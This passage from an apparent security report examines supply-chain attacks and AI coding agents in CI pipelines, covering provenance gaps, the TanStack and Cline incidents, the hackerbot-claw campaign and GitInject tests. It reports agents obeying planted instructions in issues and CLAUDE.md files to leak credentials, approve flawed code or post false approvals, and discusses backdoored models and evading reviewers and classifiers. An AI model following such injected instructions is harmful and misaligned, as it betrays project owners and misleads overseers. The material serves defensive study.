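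The Source Track covers one stage earlier. It records whether the branch's protections were active, whether the change met the review requirements and which accounts took part. This record would expose anyone who bypassed review, but the download function went through normal review. The team meant to add the function but not to lose certificate checking, and a record of the approval can't show which of these changes the team intended.

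SLSA's specification says it does not cover whether developers followed secure coding practices, or producers who make malicious software on purpose. An artifact's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so the team's application could reach the highest build level while the package that retries downloads has no provenance. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code, and GitHub's *Artifact attestations* leaves it to users to decide what they will accept.

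Ordinary malicious code gets through in the same way. On 4 August 2026, malicious versions of keyv and two other npm packages, which together have more than 500 million downloads a week, began stealing login credentials from machines that installed them. Raj (2026) traced the first wave to a commit that added the harmful files to the project's main code. The project's legitimate pipeline then built and published the result with valid signatures and provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September. Provenance helps more after someone has noticed the harm, because it identifies the commit and pipeline run that produced the package.

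A more detailed record might also show how an AI tool contributed. TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that turns a request into a specification, writes the code, checks it against the specification and signs a record of these steps. It can require approval from several people, and it keeps the agent's operating instructions in a versioned file that they can review. But the system writes both the code and the criteria for accepting it, so if it were compromised, it could omit the certificate check from both.

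### TanStack: accurate provenance for a hijacked build

A build can be compromised even when the source code is sound and the provenance is accurate. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious artifacts under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages.

As SLSA (2026) explains, the attackers first got a pipeline run to execute their code with the project's privileges. That code altered files in a cache, a store that different runs share to save time. The real release process later loaded the altered files. Code in those files took the temporary token that identified the release process and used it to publish the malicious packages. The packages' provenance listed the right repository, the right workflow (the file that lists a pipeline's steps) and the right build system. A user who checked all three against the expected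 values would have accepted the packages.

In SLSA's analysis, the weakness was in the build platform. npm's built-in provenance corresponds to Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep build steps from reaching the signing secrets. A Level 3 platform would have blocked this route, but it would not have corrected the workflow setting that let a stranger's pull request run with the project's privileges, because SLSA does not cover such settings.

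The pipeline's tests failed in this case, and both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, but by then the attackers had already used the stolen token. The standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. Such an alert would be easy to add, though an attacker who controls the release process could presumably avoid it by letting the tests pass.

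### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

TanStack's provenance at least pointed to the project's real repository. In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm determined which repository was real.

The flaw was in Trusted Publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025 so maintainers would no longer need to store long-lived publishing keys. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package, as GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived token that identifies the workflow, and npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings.

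npm identified the repository by its name, which consists of the owner's name and the project's. Names on GitHub can change hands. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository without updating npm, somebody else could sometimes register the old name and inherit the right to publish. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm ignored the number until the repository had published successfully for the first time. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) therefore limits the danger to settings that maintainers had created but never used.

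Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, puts their combined downloads at more than a million a month, so the average exposed package had few downloads. GitHub permanently reserves the names of some busier repositories, and Bloom says it left those out of its count. Bloom's researchers carried out the whole attack on a package of their own, but nobody knows whether an attacker ever used it.

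A release published this way came with valid provenance that correctly named the attacker's repository as its source, but that name was the one the maintainer had left behind. A user who compared only names could have found the name they expected, although the permanent number would have differed. Verification should therefore compare an identifier that nobody can take over. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, had already announced in April that tokens for logging in to cloud services would include permanent numbers, because the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise get into the old owner's systems.

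Since 2 October, Trusted Publishing settings expire unless the repository publishes successfully within 48 hours, and the first publication ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity. A name could still pass to a new owner in that time, but old, forgotten settings no longer let anyone publish. Zorz points out that GitHub's statement does not make clear whether settings already in use before the change were also tied to a permanent identity.

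### What a deployment approval covers

When a person has to approve a deployment, the approval may refer to one file even though the deployment reads many others. The same gap let an approved Git commit pick up a developer's notes, but here it can affect the systems that serve users.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives an example using Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files. The file presented for approval, `deploy.yml`, tells the pipeline to run Terraform. Terraform then loads a directory of other files, one of which sets the deployed application's permissions.

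1. A reviewer approves `deploy.yml`. The system records the file's name and a hash of its contents.
2. Before the deployment starts, somebody edits the permissions file so that the application may write to a storage area.
3. The system computes the hash of `deploy.yml` again. The file hasn't changed, so the hashes match and the deployment goes ahead.
4. The application now has a permission that the reviewer never considered.

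Hossen tried this with files from a public repository in which the application could previously only read the storage area. A check on the approved workflow accepted the altered files. In a second repository, the approved program decides how much review a change needs, but it takes its thresholds from a separate settings file. Editing one line in that file reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to none, and a check on the approved program didn't detect this either. Hossen made both edits on local copies and deployed nothing.

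### The authority set

Hossen defines the authority set, A(*R*, *t*), to describe what such an approval ought to cover. It contains every file in repository *R* that the run of task *t* is configured to read. In the example, it includes `deploy.yml`, the Terraform files and anything else in the repository that those files refer to. A particular run may read fewer files than it is configured to read.

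Suppose an approval binds a set of files *S*, so that a change to any of them cancels it. The binding is sound if

*S* ⊇ A(*R*, *t*)

and exact if

*S* = A(*R*, *t*).

A binding is sound if it covers everything the run is configured to read, and exact if it covers nothing else. Binding only `deploy.yml` is not sound because it leaves out the permissions file. Binding the whole repository is sound but not exact, since correcting a spelling mistake in the user manual would cancel the approval. If a tool loads every file in a directory, a sound binding must also record which files are there, or someone could add a new file without cancelling the approval.

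### How often the approved file stays the same

Hossen measured how often a check on the approved file alone would miss a relevant change. The sample came from 31 searches of public code on GitHub, each designed to find a particular way one file refers to others. The searches returned 141 candidate files in 139 repositories. Hossen worked out a provisional authority set for 30 of these, checked every reference by hand and excluded ten, seven because the full set was too hard to establish. The remaining 20 repositories had authority sets of 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

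Hossen examined up to 500 commits from each of 20 repositories, 5,251 in total. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. Hossen repeatedly resampled the repositories to obtain a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. One repository that deploys with Terraform accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

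Hossen searched only for repositories in which the approved file refers to others, so the result does not estimate how common this is in software projects generally. The commits were ordinary development with no attacker involved, and the teams may well have reviewed them before merging. The measurement shows that referenced files often change while the approved file stays the same, so a check that covers only the approved file gives an attacker or a compromised agent many opportunities to edit a referenced file later without triggering that check.

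Many deployments already avoid the problem. A hosted pipeline run records which commit started it, and if it uses the files from exactly that commit, nobody can change them between approval and deployment. The problem arises when the pipeline fetches the newest version of a branch after the reviewer has approved, or when an approval stays valid for weeks. Hossen doesn't measure how common these setups are.

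### Asking an agent which files matter

A coding agent that has just read the repository seems a natural choice for working out the authority set. Hossen gave Codex CLI and Claude Code four tasks from public repositories, three with several relevant files and one with a single relevant file. For each task, the agent had to decide which files mattered and compute one hash for the whole set. Hossen then identified the files the agent had chosen by testing which plausible set produced that hash.

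In 59 of 62 runs, the agent's record covered every file in its workspace that Hossen's audit had identified. Of those 59 records, 24 were exact and 35 included extra files, often because the agent had listed a whole directory. This is usually a safe mistake, and for one task it was arguably correct, because the tool loads the whole directory. If that task's records count as exact, the total rises from 24 to 40.

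Of the three failures, one listed file paths in the wrong format, and a checker would have rejected it. In the other two, which were more serious, Claude Code left out all 42 Terraform files from a Terraform deployment and computed a valid hash of five workflow files instead. A checker that relied on either record would have accepted any change to the Terraform files. In eight attempts at this task, Claude Code chose four different sets of files, so running it once would have given little idea of its reliability.

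The study used versions from June 2026 and just four tasks, so 59 out of 62 is a rough guide to accuracy. More importantly, nobody had compromised the agents. A compromised agent could omit the one file that an outsider plans to change, and the record would still look well formed. Hossen concludes that the checker should compute the hash itself and treat the agent's choice of files only as a suggestion.

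### Binding a commit, a file set or a manifest

The alternatives differ in what they catch and how often people have to approve again. The last column of the table shows how many new approvals each alternative would have required if it had been in force throughout the 5,251 commits.

| What the approval binds | Changes it catches | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | None to the files behind the command | 0 |
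| The approved file | Changes to that file, but not the 296 commits that changed only other relevant files | 246 |
| The exact authority set | Every change to a relevant file | 542 |
| A manifest, which is a file that lists the relevant files and their hashes | The same, if the list is exact and somebody verifies each hash | 542 |
| A commit | Every change to the repository, relevant or not | 5,251 |

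Hossen recommends binding approval to a commit wherever possible. This requires no list of relevant files, so no relevant file can be left off it. The figure of 5,251 also overstates the drawback for releases, because a team that approves each release separately would need a new approval anyway. Commit binding is unsuitable for a standing approval, such as an allow rule for a deployment command, because the next commit would end the approval.

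A file set is a reasonable compromise for standing approvals, but how often it requires new approval varies. In repositories where the approved file was a policy program, only 20 of 1,034 commits would have required it. Where the workflow depended on other automated steps stored in the same repository, 131 of 277 commits would have, almost half. People asked to approve changes that often may stop reading the requests, as they do with permission prompts.

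A manifest takes about as much effort as a file set but leaves a list that colleagues can read and correct. Both depend on a complete list. Hossen suggests taking the list from the deployment tool where possible. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that contains the configuration it used, and later carry out exactly that plan. Binding whole directories is simpler and often works, but in two of the three multi-file tasks given to the agents, one relevant file was outside the obvious directories.

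None of these bindings covers anything outside the repository, such as packages the pipeline downloads or cloud account settings. They also detect only changes made after approval. If the compromised agent adds the new permission before the reviewer approves, the hashes match and the deployment goes ahead. Binding all 44 files in the largest authority set applies the reviewer's decision to all of them, but the reviewer still has to open the permissions file and ask why a download function needs to write to storage.

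## AI agents that act inside the pipeline

Some teams also put a coding agent in the pipeline, where it starts without a developer's request. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes two such agents in the project that maintains .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failed builds and files issues about them. The other reads those issues and attempts repairs, then opens a draft pull request or, if it can't work out a fix, asks the people responsible for help.

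Workflows that run coding agents are still unusual on GitHub. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) searched about 196,000 active projects in October 2026 and found such workflows in 4,598 of them (2.3%). Among projects less than a year old, 7.9% had used such a workflow at some point, compared with 2.6% of older projects. Of the 9,265 workflows found, about 38% reviewed pull requests, 34% sorted issues, and only 6% wrote code.

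Suppose the team behind the download function has an agent sort new issues. Anyone can post an issue, so strangers write much of what the agent reads. The agent works with a temporary access token that GitHub creates for each workflow run, rather than a developer's account, and the project may also give the run secrets such as a publishing key. Nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so whoever wrote the workflow has decided in advance what the agent may do, as with an allow rule. Jha and colleagues rank agents by what people still approve. At their highest level, an agent starts maintenance work on its own, and people approve only exceptions and the policies that govern it.

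### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that somebody leads into misusing its authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

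The code that wrote the output was correct, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for that file.

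An agent that sorts issues is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts on a stranger's words using the project's token. If an issue leads the agent to change a file, GitHub checks the token and allows the change. The compiler at least received the file name in a place meant for file names, whereas the agent gets the stranger's words mixed in with its task.

Hardy's remedy only partly applies to these agents. A project can give an agent permission to label one issue and nothing else. But a reviewing agent also has the authority to give a verdict, and limiting its access to files and tokens doesn't stop a stranger from influencing that verdict.

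### What a workflow permits

GitHub's pipeline service is GitHub Actions. A workflow file lists the events that start the workflow and can limit the token's permissions and who may start a run. Outside contributors usually send pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the repository. With the ordinary pull-request trigger, a run started from a fork gets a token with limited permissions and none of the project's secrets. The `pull_request_target` trigger instead gives the run the project's own permissions and secrets. This is useful for labelling outsiders' pull requests but dangerous if the workflow runs code or loads instructions from the fork.

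Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of the agent workflows that start from an issue or comment limit who can start them, but only 19% declare the token's permissions. The rest get their project's default permissions, which may already be strict. Of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target`, 55% limit who can start them.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, traced how text from outsiders could move through 13,392 workflows to find ones a stranger could exploit. They confirmed 496 (3.7%) in which the text could reach an agent, or a script that relies on a model's answer, without an effective check. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. The method analyzes workflow files, so it can't show how often a model would follow instructions in the text.

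The same researchers examined 1,033 ready-made components for adding AI to a workflow and found that only 21 could restrict who invokes them. This is compatible with the 85% figure because Anthropic's component, by far the most used, is one of the 21, and a workflow can also add its own check.

Taking away an agent's tools doesn't always remove the risk. In a workflow from OpenAI's Codex project, an agent suggested labels for new issues and a later step applied whatever labels the answer contained. A stranger who influenced the answer would also influence which labels were applied, even though the agent had changed nothing. Wrong labels do little harm, but other workflows pass a model's answer to more powerful commands.

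### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to hostile text. Their program creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits a malicious issue or pull request as an outsider would, and inspects the result. They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent.

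Testing attacks on the real platform matters because its details determine many outcomes. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, one well-known simulator missed ten and two others missed all 14, partly because a real workflow leaves a credential on disk that the simulators don't reproduce. Tests can also make an attack look more effective than it is. One attack worked from the repository owner's account but failed from a fork, because GitHub never started the workflow.

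The table shows how many combinations of attack and workflow succeeded with at least one of the models tested.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Getting a reviewer to pass a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not applicable | 5 of 6 |
| Revealing private repositories | 0 of 1 | Not applicable | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
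| Running up the owner's AI bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The researchers found at least one weakness they rated as highly severe for every provider in the configurations they tested. Most of these configurations were the providers' published examples, but the researchers changed the trigger in Google's to `pull_request_target`. The theft of Google's model key depended on that change. Cline's agent revealed private repositories while running on GPT-4o-mini, the same small 2024 model that Bai and colleagues used. The billing attack worked everywhere but cost the owner at most $1.11 per pull request.

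The attacks on reviewers are the clearest examples of malicious assistance. In one, a pull request adds a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file containing a note to reviewers that another team handles that kind of code. Claude wrote an otherwise normal review that didn't report the flaw, though it did report it when the instruction file was absent.

When a workflow copies a stranger's pull request onto the machine, it also copies any instruction file in it, and the harness loads that file as the project's own guidance before the review begins. Apart from the billing attack, six of the nine models resisted every instruction in the text of an issue or pull request, but seven of the nine followed instructions in these files. The seven were the older Claude and GPT models and all three Gemini models, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files they were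 tested with. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, so a model that never followed the instructions could still have a true failure rate of up to 43%.

Two of the Claude attacks also worked through an instruction file on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. A credential theft attempted through a pull request's description failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face. A team therefore can't assume that a result on one platform holds on another.

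### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the access token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
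| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the agent's copy | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The same three, for trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Every project should keep the token off the disk, because doing so takes one line in the workflow and involves no trade-off. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as the key for the AI model. Restricting tools stopped the thefts but not the attacks on the reviewer's judgement, which need no tools. Removing Markdown files stopped most of the attacks on judgement, but it also rejects legitimate documentation updates, and agents increasingly load instructions from other kinds of file.

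The perfect score for restricting the agent to trusted authors is unsurprising, because all nine attacks came from outsiders. Under this restriction, a public project can't use the agent to review strangers' code, and a malicious instruction file that somebody has already merged would still take effect.

Restricting an agent to giving advice did not stop any of the attacks from achieving their original goal. The agent could no longer merge a bad change, but it could still leak a credential or give a flawed change a clean review.

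GitHub can also hold a run from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. A refusal prevents any attack, but once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same permissions as it would without the hold. The maintainer would therefore need to check for instruction files as well as review the code before approving.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan, found that it exposed the credentials for publishing Cline, and explains how in *Clinejection*. That account and Cline's *Post-mortem* describe a series of trust decisions:

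1. The workflow let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue, and it put the issue's title into the agent's instructions.
2. The agent could run shell commands, which sorting issues hardly requires. A misleading title could therefore get a stranger's code running on the workflow's machine.
3. The workflow's token could only read the code and edit issues, so the damage looked limited. But the nightly release process relied on a cache that the issue workflow could also write to, the same kind of link that attackers later exploited at TanStack.
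4. The nightly process held credentials that could publish ordinary releases too. Extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and Cline used a single npm package for both nightly and ordinary versions of its command-line tool.
5. npm relied on the token as proof of who was publishing, and users' machines relied on npm.

Khan demonstrated the first part of this chain in a copy of the repository, where the agent ran the planted command in every test. The test issue's title also included an instruction to continue sorting the issue afterwards, so a maintainer might have seen only an ordinary reply. Khan had used the cache technique elsewhere but did not report attacking Cline's release process.

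Somebody else apparently did, because several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February 2026 failed in a way that suggests a tampered cache. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records that a suspected attacker opened and closed test issues in the period up to 31 January. Khan considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it. Prompt injection therefore probably led to the theft of the npm token, though neither account proves it.

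Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January and got no useful response. After Khan published it on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The maintainers deleted the wrong npm token, but npm's management page showed no active tokens, so they believed they had finished. They told Khan so even after an anonymous person had claimed to hold working credentials.

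At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added installation script that also installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) counts about 4,000 downloads, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

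Cline and the official advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describe OpenClaw as non-malicious. Likhith calls it dangerous because it can run permanently in the background with access to files, credentials and the command line. Both descriptions can be true. Nobody has shown that the attacker used OpenClaw to control a victim's machine, but users received a second agent that they hadn't chosen.

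StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the release within 14 minutes because it had no provenance and came from a user's account instead of the automated release process. Likhith writes that earlier versions had come through Trusted Publishing, but Cline lists the move to Trusted Publishing among its fixes. Either way, an old token that still worked was enough to publish the release without Trusted Publishing.

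Cline has since removed agents from issue sorting and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also now tests whether revoked credentials still work, rather than relying on a management page.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Within days of the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking other projects' workflows. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, though nobody has confirmed how much a person directed it. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026. They work for Datadog, a monitoring company the account targeted.

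Most of the affected workflows had no agent in them. Some ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's permissions, and others inserted a branch or file name into a command without checking it. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) gives the number of compromised projects as four, five and six of seven in different places, and the only evidence for some of these compromises is suspicious delays in the logs.

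In the worst case, an attacker stole an access token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Nineteen minutes after the workflow ran, the attacker used the token to change the repository directly. The attacker also used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file for Trivy's editor extension.

At Datadog, the attacker also ran a command in a workflow that could write to the repository. But company-wide rules protected the main code and release tags and stopped workflows from approving pull requests. The attacker could only add a harmless commit on a new branch, and the workflow held no critical secrets.

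In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, Robinson (2026) recommends similar limits. Tokens should be read-only by default, privileged workflows should never run code from forks, and testing should be separate from release. A maintainer should also review every change to a workflow file.

### The reviewer that refused

One target, ambient-code/platform, had an AI reviewer. The attacker's pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter a file, push the change and post a false approval. The reviewer's workflow used `pull_request_target`, let anyone start it and loaded CLAUDE.md from the attacker's fork. According to Sharma, the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the instructions as an attack, refused to follow them and warned the maintainers not to merge. It did so again when a second pull request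 presented similar instructions as review guidelines. An agent that sorts issues at Datadog also refused two malicious requests.

Sharma says that this workflow departed from Anthropic's advice and that no official example lets every user start the agent. But Isbarov and colleagues report that Anthropic's example for sorting issues does, and they tested it unchanged. Copying an official example is therefore not a complete safeguard, although the Claude models resisted the attacks on the issue-sorting workflow.

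The refusals are evidence that a model can recognise poisoned project instructions outside a laboratory, even when its harness presents them as trusted. But those instructions were for conspicuous misbehaviour. A model has much less reason to suspect the subtler instruction in GitInject, which is to leave one kind of flaw to another team. Sharma also calls Claude's detection the only defence that held, although the workflow limited the agent to viewing pull requests, listing issues and commenting. A model that followed the instructions could not have pushed the change, but it could still have posted the false approval.

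An attacker can also keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.217,

so *p* would be about 0.0024, or one success in about 400 attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this is only a rough conversion, but four refusals would be unsurprising even from a considerably weaker model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated chance was 58.4% in just ten attempts.

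Hamsen and colleagues recommend a design that depends less on the model's judgement. In their example, an agent sorts pull requests into three categories. It can read one file, which contains the pull request's title, and write its answer to another. A later step checks that the answer is one of the three permitted words. If it is, a separate step applies the label, and only that step receives the token. A stranger who completely controls the agent's answer can do no worse than choose the wrong label. This comes close to Hardy's remedy, but it works because somebody can list the acceptable answers in advance. The same check would not stop an attacker from making a code review agent answer "no problems found", because that has to be an acceptable answer.

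## Does malicious assistance escape checks built for malicious code?

An AI reviewer's "no problems found" may be one of several approvals behind a release, along with a developer's consent, passing tests, a colleague's review and a valid signature. The argument that malicious assistance can get past all of them has four steps:

1. The harm need not sit in an object that somebody can inspect. It may lie in a command, an explanation or a verdict.
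2. Each check relies partly on the ones before it.
3. One AI tool works on many projects, so an attacker who compromises it once can reach them all.
4. Existing checks therefore give less protection against malicious assistance than their number suggests.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that malicious assistance escapes every check, and it doesn't depend on how often attackers try it.

### Is the threat new?

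A sceptic could reply that security engineers have known this threat for decades under other names. Thompson's compiler was already a trusted tool that put malicious code into other people's programs. The insider threat, in which somebody with legitimate access works against their own organisation, is older still. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explicitly compares AI agents with insiders. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote this guidance, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. They warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent's legitimate access "while appearing to function normally", and they want organisations to handle AI agents within their existing security frameworks.

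The sceptic is mostly right that this kind of threat is old, but old problems can still lack a full solution. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a version of Thompson's attack that persists through the build of a whole Linux distribution without a corrupt compiler. The attack uses `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries, so it can infect programs written in different languages.

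Malicious assistance is also harder to test for. Source code determines how a correct compiler should behave, so Wheeler could arrange for two unrelated compilers to lead to identical output. A request for a download function doesn't determine the code, so two honest agents will write different functions, and a difference between them doesn't show that either is malicious.

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, suggests a looser comparison. Several models each write a solution, and each solution gets a score for how natural it looks to the other models. If a solution *c* consists of |*c*| tokens (short pieces of text) *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, its fit with model *M* is

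L(*c*, *M*) = (1/|*c*|) Σ log P(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁, *M*).

This is the average log probability that *M* assigns to each token, given the earlier ones. The system chooses the solution with the best average fit across the other models. A compromised model's code should score too low to be chosen if the other models don't share its flaw and the harmful part makes up a large share of the code.

A disabled certificate check is too small a change for this method to detect. If, for illustration, the download function had 300 tokens and the other models gave ten of them a probability 20 times lower than usual, the average log-probability per token would fall by only (10 × ln 20)/300, or about 0.1. Harmless differences in style could easily have as large an effect. McDanel proposes the method but does not test it.

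Attackers also lose reliability. Thompson's additions worked every time, but Roesner and Kohno found that whether poisoning a self-improving agent worked depended on the model and on other factors the attacker couldn't control.

The comparison with insiders is more useful in practice because insider threats already have remedies, such as giving each person only the access they need. But thousands of organisations use a popular coding tool, while an insider usually works for one.

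### Harm has to surface somewhere

A malicious instruction causes harm only when an agent writes code, takes an action, or misleads somebody into doing either. A check could catch the harm at that point. If the agent disables certificate checking, the line is visible in the pull request. If it tries to send a password to a stranger, the harness has to run a command, which a classifier or a firewall can block.

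This objection refutes the first step if that step means there is nothing to inspect. A weaker claim still holds, which is that fewer checks get a chance to catch a malicious command. A command that steals a password goes through only the checks on the developer's machine, so a team with five checks may have just one that could stop it. Code goes through all five, but a deliberate flaw in it can look like an ordinary mistake.

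Closing one route can also push the harm into another. In their article on coding assistants as an attacker's shell, Liu and colleagues report testing 314 malicious instructions, planted in rule files, on mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Removing the assistant's direct terminal access did not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could put the harmful calls into source code that the developer would later run. This is an improvement because a reviewer has a chance to find the calls, but they can also spread with the code to other machines. The success rates are out of date because recent models resist planted instructions much better, but an attack that succeeded could still move from the terminal into the code.

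### Checks that miss the same things

There is plenty of reason to think that checks rely on one another. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that reviewers who concentrate on the change they were told about overlook edits to other files, such as the pipeline's configuration. It calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, but gives no figures. It also points out that passing tests provide no independent assurance if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

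Adding another model to judge the agent doesn't necessarily help. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe a circular dependency, since text that misleads an agent may also mislead the model judging it. They acknowledge that tight limits on the judge's input and task can reduce this danger. Anthropic's classifier has such limits.

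An illustrative calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a change or action has to pass three checks. The first catches 13.6% of attacks, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and each of the others catches 50%. If the checks are independent, the share that passes is

(1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.216,

or 21.6%. If each of the later checks instead catches only 10% of the attacks that reach it, the share is

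(1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.700,

or 70%. Apart from the 13.6%, these figures are assumptions, and the testers were judging commands that looked dangerous.

The checks' reliance on one another can't explain the whole rise to 70%. If a later check caught half of all attacks, at most half could get past it, even if all three checks caught the same ones. For 70% to get through, the later checks must also be less effective against malicious assistance than against the flaws they are usually used to catch. An attacker can cause this by choosing a flaw that all of them let through, and that freedom to choose may matter more than the checks' reliance on one another.

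Some checks are close to independent. If Anthropic's testers and its classifier had missed dangerous commands independently of each other, about 100 of the 1,053 would have got past both, and 110 actually did. The classifier, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, added a great deal of protection there. A scanner doesn't rely on those explanations either. So the second step of the argument is true of many teams' checks, but a team can make it less true by adding checks that don't use evidence from the agent.

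### More users, more witnesses

Many compromises affect only one project. A line planted in a team's own instruction file affects that team, while a tampered extension or a poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it. Wider reach also increases the attacker's risk of discovery, because each additional victim might notice.

If each of *n* users independently has a probability *d* of noticing, the chance that at least one of them does is

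1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If *d* were 1%, discovery would be nearly certain among 5,000 users, which was Cursor's upper estimate for the tampered extension in its marketplace. Among 20 users, the chance of discovery would be about 18%.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses public write-ups to reconstruct 12 ordinary malware attacks, in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days. Attacks that nobody has discovered are missing from this sample.

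Flaws that look like ordinary mistakes last far longer. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm package version and the publication of the vulnerability. Most of these flaws were presumably accidents, and AI tools that search for vulnerabilities may shorten the delay. Still, a disabled certificate check resembles these flaws more than it resembles a program that steals passwords on installation. If each user has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing the problem, the chance that any of 5,000 users will notice it is only about 5%.

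Even a developer who finds the disabled check will probably assume the agent was careless and restore the check, and the other 4,999 users will not hear about it.

An attacker can also reach many users but harm only a few. McDanel imagines a model that writes exploitable code only when it encounters a particular copyright notice. The SolarWinds attackers similarly exploited only a small share of the customers who received their backdoor. Wide reach is therefore most useful to an attacker when the harm is inconspicuous or selective, and this kind of attack is a poor choice for anyone who wants to steal passwords from thousands of people at once.

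### What attackers have used so far

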